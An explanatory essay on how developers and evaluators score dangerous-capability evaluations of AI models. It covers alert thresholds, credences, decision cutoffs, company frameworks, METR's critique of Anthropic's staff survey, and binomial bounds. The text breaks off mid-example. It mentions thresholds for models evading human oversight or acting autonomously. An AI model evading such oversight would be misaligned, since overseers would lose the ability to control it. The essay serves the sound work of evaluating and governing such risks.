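# Scoring Dangerous-Capability Evaluations: Threshold Verdicts and Calibrated Probabilities

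## What a dangerous-capability evaluation reports

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a set of tests and expert judgements meant to show whether an AI model could enable or carry out severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks unaided. AI companies run these evaluations on their most capable models, usually before a release, and outside evaluators, including government institutes, run their own. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper arguing for these evaluations, warned that a general-purpose model could learn skills such as weapons design or cyber offence without its developer intending it, which is why models need to be tested for them.

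Companies have since made promises that depend on evaluation results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists capability thresholds first among the features the policies share. A capability threshold is a level of real-world ability, described in words, at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. The published result of an evaluation may be a verdict, a categorical report that the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or might have. It may be a credence, the probability an evaluator assigns to the model having crossed the threshold. Or it may be a phrase such as "low risk", which leaves the reader to guess both the verdict and the credence.

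### From test runs to a decision

The developer of Juniper, a hypothetical model, worries that the model could break into the network of a company with ordinary, competent defences and take control of it, given a target and no further human help. The developer makes that ability its capability threshold. Its testers then set Juniper 50 tasks in a sealed practice network. Forty are short exercises, such as finding the flaw in a small program, and ten are whole intrusions with many stages. Juniper solves 20 of the exercises and none of the intrusions, so it scores 40%.

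The score also depends on how testers mark incomplete runs. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful*, point out that under all-or-nothing marking, a model that simulates 90% of a procedure correctly and makes a mistake at the end scores zero. If Juniper got halfway through each intrusion on average and the testers gave credit for completed stages, the same runs would earn 25 points out of 50. Gekker and colleagues think requiring full completion is appropriate when the concern is a model acting alone, and partial credit is appropriate when the concern is a model helping a human who could finish the job.

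The next step, going from the score to a belief about the threshold, takes the most judgement. The score covers only 50 tasks, while the threshold concerns real networks with defenders who react. To connect them, an evaluator needs a threat model, which is an account of who might do the harm, by what route, and what currently stops them. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses "evaluations" for the structured tests and "assessment" for the wider process, which also includes experts' analysis of what the results imply.

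In biology, a test of writing protocols is only weak evidence of the real-world ability to carry them out. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found that AI had no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. The trial doesn't show that any current model is safe, because it used models from mid-2025 and a null result in 153 people does not prove that the effect is zero.

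Some published reports leave this step out. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes that complaint about OpenAI's biology tests of its model o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. According to the critique, OpenAI did not explain how it drew this conclusion from the scores, or what scores would have changed its mind. The critic thought the same results, several of which were at or above the human expert baseline, suggested that o3 already had dangerous capabilities.

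The last step is to decide whether to release the model, restrict it, add safeguards, or test further. Gekker and colleagues would design the evaluation backwards from this decision, because it determines which errors matter. A miss, meaning a verdict of "not crossed" on a model that has crossed the threshold, can put a dangerous model into general use. A false alarm, meaning a verdict of "crossed" on a model that has not, holds back a useful product. Gekker and colleagues add that an overly strict evaluation may lose people's trust by the time a real risk emerges.

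### Three meanings of "threshold"

People at every point of this chain talk about "the threshold", and they mean different quantities.

When testers say "threshold", they often mean the alert score, the test result at which a developer treats the capability threshold as possibly crossed. Juniper's developer has set it at 30% of the tasks, and Juniper scored above that. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach of defining the capability level at which misuse could occur, then mapping it to a concrete, measurable score. The mapping can include a margin. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its "alert thresholds" to be reached slightly before the capability levels, in case a model gets to those levels before the next assessment. A model can therefore trigger an alert while still some way short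 of the dangerous capability, so an alert is a reason to investigate further.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* quotes OpenAI's definition of its "critical" cyber capability threshold. A model reaches it if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and execute novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The definition includes no test score, so somebody has to judge whether the number of exercises a model solves shows that it has reached the threshold.

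A real case shows the two coming apart. In the cyber tests that Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes, the model solved 11 of 12 challenges in an older hard set and none of 13 in a newer set end to end. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had met the alert threshold and had not reached the capability level. Those statements are compatible, because one concerns a test result and the other an ability in the world. (Pooling the two sets would give 11 out of 25, or 44%, a figure that describes performance on neither.)

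Whoever has to act on the result needs a third quantity, the decision cutoff. This is the probability of crossing above which acting as if the model has crossed the threshold has a lower expected cost than not acting. Suppose extra safeguards for Juniper cost $5 million and would prevent the entire expected loss of $100 million from releasing it without them if it has crossed. At a 5% probability of crossing, the expected loss without safeguards is $5 million, which equals their cost, so the cutoff is 5%. The cutoff depends only on these costs, not on how many tasks Juniper solved.

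Other papers use "threshold" in further senses. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi test a model against a "safety threshold", which is a success rate over repeated trials. The "risk threshold" in Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) is an unacceptable level of risk, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A sentence like "the model is below the threshold" is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies which kind of threshold it refers to.

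### Success rate, credence and probability of harm

Juniper's 40% is a success rate on test tasks, not the probability that the model is dangerous, though readers can easily confuse the two.

Juniper's evaluator estimates a 7% probability that Juniper has crossed the threshold. The evaluator gives the most weight to the ten failed intrusions, because they resemble the threshold far more closely than the short exercises do. The estimate is above zero partly because ten tasks are few and partly because of the elicitation gap, which is the difference between what a model did under test and what it could do with better prompting, tools, training or computing budget. No formula converts 40% into 7%, and another evaluator with the same results might have decent reasons for saying 3% or 15%.

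The credence can also be higher than the score. If every task in the set were harder than anything the threshold requires, a model that solved only 5% of them might deserve a credence of 60%. Gekker and colleagues point out that whether a model succeeding at 5% of tasks is dangerous depends on the threat model. One factor is what happens when an attack fails. An attack that works on 10% of attempts has about an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts, which is alarming if failures have no consequences for the attacker and much less so if the first one alerts the defenders. A capability threshold can therefore include a success rate. In an example from Gekker and colleagues, the threshold is code that spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time.

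Estimating the probability of harm takes a further step. Even if Juniper has crossed the threshold, harm requires someone who wants to use it this way, gets access to it, chooses a target whose loss would be severe and isn't stopped. CSIS describes this as a ladder on which a state or criminal group already has many of the rungs, a novice has few, and the model adds only some of the missing ones. Suppose the chance that all of this happens within a year of release without extra safeguards is 2% if Juniper has crossed the threshold and negligible if it has not. The probability of harm is then 7% of 2%, or 0.14%, about one in 700.

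Even a 0.14% chance of harm can justify adding safeguards. If the harm would cost $5 billion, the expected loss is $7 million, more than the $5 million cost of the safeguards. (The $100 million loss used to set the cutoff was 2% of the same $5 billion.) So the developer should add the safeguards even though its evaluator thinks the model is 93% likely not to have crossed the threshold.

The 2% is the weakest figure in this calculation. Google DeepMind calls its harm estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios "highly uncertain" because historical and empirical data are lacking, and it does not try to quantify downstream risk from models that speed up AI research. The Frontier Model Forum says that risk thresholds measure risk directly but are difficult to implement reliably. Gekker and colleagues advise relying mainly on capability thresholds, on which experts can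 more easily agree. That seems sensible, but a verdict about a capability threshold is not an estimate of harm. A capability threshold can also be defined partly in terms of harm. Google DeepMind's definition of its first cyber level refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", so its evaluators need some view about harm to decide whether a model has reached that level.

### What "pass" means

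"Pass" is a bad word for the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation because it can mean either that the model succeeded at the task, as in test scoring, or that it did not show the dangerous capability. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, used the test-scoring meaning, so meeting an evaluation's "pass" condition was a sign of approaching danger. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) promised a mitigation plan for any model that passed. By February 2025 it had replaced "pass condition" in the corresponding sentence with the much clearer "alert threshold".

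Most readers will take "passed" to mean that the model was found safe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a company official saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". That bar was good behaviour, specifically staying within what the user had authorised, so meeting it would have been reassuring. In capability tests, the two meanings conflict. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how companies implicitly used low benchmark scores as their argument for safety, so a model could pass its safety review by doing badly on a biology test. "Juniper passed its cyber evaluation" could mean that it broke into the practice network or that it failed to.

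The wording "crossed", "not crossed" and "not ruled out" avoids this. "Crossed" covers what Google DeepMind calls "reached". "Not ruled out" means that the available evidence leaves open whether the model has crossed the threshold, not that the model has an intermediate level of ability. The verdict can therefore change while the model stays the same. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but concluded after further analysis that it had not.

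Careless reporting blurs this distinction. Infosecurity Magazine opened its article on Astra, an OpenAI model then in testing, by reporting that OpenAI had assessed the model's cyber capabilities as "critical". Two paragraphs later, it gave OpenAI's actual position in August 2026, that it "couldn't rule out" that level.

### Same verdict, different credences

A verdict of "crossed" or "not crossed" is accurate if it matches whether the model had crossed the threshold. Credences are accurate to the extent that they are high for models that had crossed it and low for models that had not, and that claims given a credence of 10% are true about one time in ten.

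An evaluator can do well on one count and badly on the other. Suppose two evaluators examine Juniper, and each writes "not crossed" whenever crossing seems less likely than not. Evaluator A has a credence of 2% that Juniper has crossed and Evaluator B has 40%, so they publish the same verdict. If Juniper has not crossed, both verdicts are accurate, although A's credence was much nearer the truth. If it has crossed, both verdicts are misses, although B had serious doubts that it did not report. With its cutoff of 5%, the developer would release the model without extra safeguards on A's credence and add them on B's, but it cannot tell from the verdict which credence the evaluator holds.

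## How developers decide whether a threshold has been crossed

The two evaluators of Juniper wrote "not crossed" whenever crossing seemed less likely than not. A developer can choose a stricter rule and treat the model as having crossed the threshold unless the evidence makes that very unlikely. The stricter rule shifts the burden of proof from showing that the model has crossed the threshold to showing that it hasn't. Evaluator B's credence of 40% leads to "not crossed" under the lenient rule and "not ruled out" under the strict one.

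Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all issued verdicts of the strict kind, but none of them bases the verdict on a test score alone. The score is evidence in an argument that people inside the company judge.

### What the tests settle

Google DeepMind gives test scores the most formal role. When a model reaches an alert score, as Gemini 3 Pro did, the company examines it more closely.

Anthropic specified its tests in advance until October 2024. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, explains why it stopped. Tests chosen beforehand might miss new dangers or give a warning well before a model reached the real threshold, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The 2024 version instead called for "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds".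 Anthropic also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between current models and the thresholds because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and says that Anthropic cannot yet give specific advance detail on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The threshold for automated research shows why. Anthropic will consider a model to have crossed it "if we determine" either that its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the change. No benchmark measures either of these directly. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it has revised the wording twice since February.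 The phrase "if we determine" also means that Anthropic has to show that a model has crossed the threshold, whereas under the 2024 rule it had to show that a model was still far away.

*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of its current safety policy, describes two levels of model capability. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the policy, objects that the policy contains almost nothing about the evaluations themselves. Readers have to look for those in system cards, the documents that companies publish alongside a model to describe its testing.

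Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents on his blog thezvi, sees all the companies moving towards "holistic" assessment, in which they run many tests and then make an overall judgment. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one whose leaders only want to appear safe. He has found the three companies' decisions reasonable so far, but notes that none of them is willing to commit to anything. The companies have a good reason to avoid fixed tests, because a test that was hard last year may be easy now. But outsiders can't check whether a company followed its own rule, because the rule no longer specifies any result that would count as crossing the threshold.

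### Who decides

At Anthropic, subject experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination". They report it afterwards to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the same risk.

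Outside reviewers can comment in public but have no vote. Anthropic requires itself to bring them in when it has both concluded that a model crosses the automated-research threshold and cut so much from the public report that readers can't judge that conclusion for themselves. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model has not crossed the threshold, it therefore doesn't have to get the outside review that might have caught the mistake. The Trust can still ask for a review, and Anthropic can commission one voluntarily, as it did with METR in 2026.

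OpenAI's arrangement is similar. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff oversees the *Preparedness Framework* and recommends what safeguards a model needs, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In both companies, the people who make that decision are also responsible for the revenue that a delayed release would lose.

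A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, so a Critical verdict can interrupt the company's own research.

### Verdicts given as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" safeguards, a stricter set that includes filters on dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force had separate steps for a preliminary assessment, a comprehensive assessment and a "capability decision". Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Under the policy, the stricter safeguards applied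 unless there was a positive case that a model was far from the threshold.

OpenAI did the same in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, treating the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. Later accounts can easily omit that qualification. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) describes OpenAI's earlier systems as "classified at the High threshold", a label that doesn't show whether OpenAI had found that a model reached the threshold or was only taking a precaution.

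In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in GPT-6 Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would respond by expanding its testing, pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slowing Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

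On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that "preliminary evidence" suggested Astra "may meet" the Critical cybersecurity threshold. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company restricted access to the model's strongest cyber tools and warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it.

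OpenAI took the precaution 25 days before it judged the model to be Critical. If it had waited for proof, it would have worked on the model under its ordinary security during that time. This supports acting early, although nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its judgement. A developer can also start with a "not ruled out" verdict and clear the model after further analysis, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

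Google's wording for Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September 2026, is even weaker. In its safety report, quoted by thezvi, the company wrote that "we cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". "Unmitigated" means without safeguards. The thresholds concern help with high-impact cyberattacks, information useful for biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight.

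This sentence contains two hedges. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching some thresholds, whereas OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had crossed one. Somebody who felt certain that Argon had crossed none of them could still have written Google's sentence, so readers can learn very little from it about how likely Google thinks a crossing is. The wording does fit a system built around alert scores, and Google did add new safeguards in response. Mowshowitz was similarly frustrated that the report often gave scores without any way to tell what they meant.

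### The survey on automated research

A developer needs other evidence once its tests become too easy. Anthropic faced this problem in its first risk report, from February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could automate research and development. It worried most about AI research, because a model that sped it up could bring on every other danger sooner.

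Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists five pieces of evidence. First, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 (47%) of the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. Second, it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in an internal machine-learning set. Third, it scored 0.613 on another internal set, modelled on the work of Anthropic's own researchers. Anthropic had set a "rule-out threshold" of 0.6 for that set, meaning that a lower score would have counted as evidence that the model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The person who designed the tests chose 0.6 by judgement. In the terms used for Juniper, Opus 4.6 had narrowly passed the alert score. Fourth, Anthropic's tracking of how fast its models improve suggested steady progress, though Anthropic had low confidence in this evidence.

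That left the fifth item, a survey of 16 members of technical staff. Anthropic says it asked them whether there was a better than 50% chance that, within three months, improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and lets it work on long tasks) could turn it into a "drop-in replacement" for one of its entry-level researchers. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Staff said the model could not manage week-long, ambiguous tasks on its own and lacked the organisational context to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

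Asking about entry-level researchers makes some sense because a model that cannot replace the most junior member of a research team presumably cannot replace the whole team. A confident "no" to the easier question would therefore imply a "no" to the harder one. However, the survey could not support a confident "no", and METR explained why after Anthropic gave it the list of questions and other unpublished material.

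The lowest answer a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that this answer could mean any probability from zero to just under 50%. Fifteen people who each believed the chance was 2% would have given the same answers as fifteen who each believed it was 40%, so the difference between Evaluator A and Evaluator B was lost before anyone wrote a verdict.

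The answers were also less unanimous than Anthropic's summary suggested. Five of the 16 respondents at first chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but it thought people might feel more pushed towards a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form. Following up only the worrying answers also corrects mistakes in just one direction, because Anthropic would not have contacted someone who misread the question as harder than it was and so answered "unlikely".

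One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them among those who thought the model fell short. According to METR, an accurate summary would have been that fifteen respondents put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and that one did not directly answer.

METR had several other objections:

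- The survey bore the title "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its opening line told staff that Anthropic would use it to rule the next safety level in or out. The table with the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Employees could easily guess which answer was convenient.
- METR had run randomised trials on how AI affects programmers' productivity, and that experience made it doubt that people judge such effects well. It doubted still more that they could judge the upper limits of a model they had barely used.
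- Anthropic had argued only that the model could not fully automate research. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans merely chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.
- Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for automation in every other field without arguing for it. METR thought the assumption likely to be right, but wanted to see the argument.

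METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of evidence from outside the report. This included its own tests of the model and the lack of any credible account, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone. Anthropic's procedure has to be judged without the evidence from public use, which did not exist when Anthropic reached its verdict. The verdict may well have been correct, and later evidence supports it, but the evidence published at the time did not justify that much confidence.

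The correction came through the review itself. On 27 April 2026 METR gave Anthropic two versions. In the original, which METR recommends to readers, it faulted the company for counting a missing answer as a negative one. It left that complaint out of the updated version because it expected Anthropic to make clear that one respondent had never directly answered. It also expected Anthropic to describe the assumed scaffolding improvements as "modest", the word in the survey itself, since leaving the word out made the survey result sound slightly stronger than it was. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review during this pilot, and METR reports that it redacted nothing. (Anthropic later changed a different February rating, from "very low" to "low", over a gap in its chemical and biological safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with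 its bioweapon filters off*.)

METR advised that the next survey ask more people, use neutral wording, and either add an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or let people write in any percentage. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, again reports internal survey results, alongside task-based tests and examples of where the model fell short of the company's researchers.

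### Mythos 5.1 and a small panel of experts

Anthropic already treats Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. The open question was whether it had also crossed the next threshold, which concerns new weapons. A model crosses that threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and perhaps hundreds of such specialists worldwide.

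Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold. Outside reviewers who worked from the public evidence agreed that it probably had not, but were uneasy about how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied mostly on experts who had worked with the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance weak. There may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

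Consulting more experts makes it less likely that all of them will miss a crossed threshold. Suppose that 30% of qualified experts would, after working with a model, recognise that it had crossed the threshold, and the rest would miss it. Three experts chosen at random would all miss it about 34% of the time (0.7 cubed), and nine would all miss it about 4% of the time. Real experts share training and assumptions, so the chance that all nine miss it is likely to be higher than 4%.

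The reviewers also doubted one of the automated tests, which could otherwise make up for a small panel. In an RNA sequence design task, Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two or three hours, and gave the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes). The reviewers priced those tokens at about $50 and comparable scientists at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had between two and ten times the resources. If so, the comparison may understate what Mythos 5.1 can do. Running the task again with more time and tokens would show whether its score keeps rising. The reviewers also found no new automated test for this threshold since 28 May 2026.

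They were most concerned that they saw no sign of a third party checking the chemical and biological evidence before release, though Anthropic had shown outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for other risks, such as the model acting on its own. When a verdict depends on the subjective judgement of a few people, asking a few others with access to the unpublished material would be an easy way to find out how much the verdict depends on who was asked.

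### The cutoff behind "not ruled out"

No finite number of tests or experts can reduce the probability that a model has crossed a threshold to zero, so "not ruled out", taken literally, would apply to every model. When a developer does rule out a crossing, it has decided that the remaining probability is small enough to ignore. Where "not ruled out" leads to the same safeguards as "crossed", as it did for Opus 4, the probability above which the developer will no longer rule out a crossing is its cutoff for applying those safeguards, whether or not anyone has written it down.

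Juniper's evaluator has a credence of 7% that the threshold has been crossed. A developer that rules out crossing below 10% would write "not crossed" and release the model without extra safeguards. One that rules it out only below 5% would write "not ruled out" and add them. A reader who sees only the verdicts might conclude that the evaluators disagreed about the model, even though both developers have the same evidence and credence. If the safeguards cost $5 million and would prevent an expected loss of $100 million when the threshold has been crossed, only the developer with the 5% cutoff is acting correctly.

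The same calculation can start from a cutoff and find the costs that would justify it. Someone who treats anything below 50% as ruled out is acting as though the safeguards cost half as much as the loss they prevent. For Juniper, that would mean an expected loss of $10 million instead of $100 million. A cutoff of 1%, the figure in METR's suggested survey option, would fit a loss of $500 million. Anthropic never announced a 50% cutoff for catastrophe, and its survey asked about replacing a junior researcher, which is a lower bar than the capability threshold. But the survey's only dividing line at the low end was 50%, so its answers couldn't separate a probability of 1% from one of 49%. That makes the question poorly suited to a decision about automated research, where Anthropic wrote that the stakes could be a multiple of those in any of its other threat models.

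A single cutoff will not serve every threshold either, because different thresholds call for different responses. Suppose a Critical verdict on Juniper would halt development at a cost of $50 million. If the expected loss stayed at $100 million, the cutoff would rise to 50%, and a credence of 7% would not justify the halt. If the more dangerous capability also raised the expected loss to $2 billion, the cutoff would fall to 2.5%, and the same credence would justify it. When OpenAI wrote in August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it was willing to slow its own work because of that doubt. It did not publish the probability it had in mind, or how low that probability would have had to be for the company to carry on.

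## What test results show about the threshold

Any such probability depends partly on test scores, which vary by chance. Suppose a developer sets an alert score of 10 successes on 20 tasks, and a model would solve 45% of such tasks in the long run. The model averages nine successes, so it should fall short, but it will reach the alert score in about 41% of evaluations. A model that would solve 55% of the tasks averages eleven successes but will score below ten about 25% of the time.

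These percentages come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of successes when trials are independent and all have the same success rate. Longer tests reduce the error, but slowly. With 100 tasks and an alert score of 50, the 45% model still sets off the alert about 18% of the time. It takes about 500 tasks, with an alert score of 250, to bring that down to around 1%.

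### What a run of failures rules out

On the hardest tasks a model may not succeed at all, and the evaluator then wants to know how high its true success rate could still be. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent trial, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%, because any higher success rate would produce n straight failures less than one time in 20. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

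p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For zero successes in 30 trials, the bound is 9.5%. By the same equation, an evaluator needs 59 trials without a success to rule out a success rate of 5%, 299 to rule out 1%, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the bound, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

Juniper's ten failed intrusions, on their own, leave an upper bound of 26% on the success rate. If the capability threshold were success on 10% of attempts, as in the example from Gekker and colleagues, a model exactly at the threshold would fail all ten about 35% of the time.

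An evaluator also needs enough trials to show that a model's success rate is below the threshold when it is. A model with a true success rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a success. If it succeeds even once, the evaluator can't rule out a 5% rate, because doing so with one success takes 93 trials. The 55% is the test's power, which is the chance that it supports the conclusion the evaluator is looking for when that conclusion is true.

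Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the burden of proof on the claim that a capability is absent. They assume that the success rate is at or above the safety threshold, and accept the claim only if seeing so few successes would be very unlikely under that assumption. They applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting an absent capability had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

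### Trials that resemble each other

The bound is much weaker when trials are not independent. Suppose the 30 trials are ten attempts at each of three tasks, and the model either always or never succeeds at a given task. The repeated attempts then add no information, so the evaluator effectively has three trials, and the upper bound is 63% instead of 9.5%.

The dependence is usually less extreme. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each cluster of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With ten trials per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. Thirty trials then provide about as much information as 16 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 17%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and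 recommends modelling the dependence directly where it is large.

Published reports often leave out the data a reader would need to make the correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts produced a harmful response at least once, but not the share of all responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

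### Stopping early

An evaluator who gets an unwelcome success may be tempted to start again. Suppose the true success rate is 5% and the evaluator needs 59 straight failures to report that the rate is below 5%. A single batch of 59 attempts leads to a false report about 5% of the time. If the evaluator runs up to five batches and reports the first one without a success, the chance of a false report rises to 22%.

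Sequential tests let an evaluator check the results after every trial without this problem. The classic version, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, compares two success rates, say 5% (too high) and 1% (low enough). After each trial, the evaluator updates the ratio of the results' likelihood under the first rate to their likelihood under the second. The ratio starts at 1, and each success multiplies it by 5, while each failure multiplies it by about 0.96 (0.95 divided by 0.99). The evaluator reports a low rate if the ratio falls to 1/20 and a high rate if it reaches 20.

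Reaching 1/20 takes 73 straight failures, and each success requires about 39 more failures. For a model with a true rate of 1%, the test takes roughly 115 trials on average. A fixed-length test with error rates of at most 5% in each direction would need 181 trials, so the reduction here is a little over a third. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average reductions of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

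*agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents, applies a test of this kind to harmful outcomes. It includes a proof that the limit on the chance of wrongly certifying an agent holds however often the tester checks the results. The proof assumes that every episode carries at least the unacceptable level of risk, but the risk can vary between episodes.

Testing many capabilities creates a similar problem. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities, and the evaluator tests each one separately with a 5% chance of wrongly calling it absent. The chance of at least one mistake is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt, divides the 5% error chance for each test by ten. Ruling out a 5% success rate then takes 104 straight failures for each capability instead of 59.

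Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn against strict corrections of this kind because they can hide real risks. The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to tests with opposite starting assumptions. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss experiments that start by assuming a model gives people no extra ability to cause harm, so a stricter test makes danger harder to detect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start by assuming the capability is present, so a stricter test makes it harder to declare a model safe.

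### The power of red-team benchmarks

Kaur examined eight benchmarks that people cite as evidence of safety. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful output, and the harm rate is the share of prompts that produce it. The harm rate depends on a model's safeguards as well as its abilities, but the same statistics apply.

Kaur assumed that an old model has a harm rate of 1% and a new one has a rate of 0.5%. Across eight benchmarks, the chance of detecting that improvement ranged from 14.9%, for a set of 250 prompts, to 59.3%, for a set of 2,100. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, had a 22.6% chance. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. The benchmarks don't all measure the same thing (the smallest tests whether models refuse harmless requests), so the percentages show the effect of sample size, not which benchmark is best.

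The same benchmarks are better for showing that one model's harm rate is low. Zero harmful responses to 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, which rules out a rate of 1% but not 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% rate would still give no harmful responses about 59% of the time. Kaur uses these results to argue against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless, and Kaur's argument seems right for common harms. But if a harm occurs once in 100,000 prompts, even a test of 10,000 prompts would produce no example about 90% of the time.

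### From a score to a credence

An upper bound such as 9.5% means that a higher success rate would rarely have produced so many failures. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is lower, because that chance also depends on how plausible a high rate was before the test. Bayes' rule combines that prior plausibility with the test results.

The evaluator's 7% credence for Juniper could have come about like this. After seeing only the short exercises, the evaluator thought there was a 20% chance, called the prior, that Juniper had crossed the threshold. The alert score for the ten whole intrusions is one success, and Juniper had none. Suppose that 30% of models that have crossed the threshold would have no successes, and so would 95% of models that have not crossed it.

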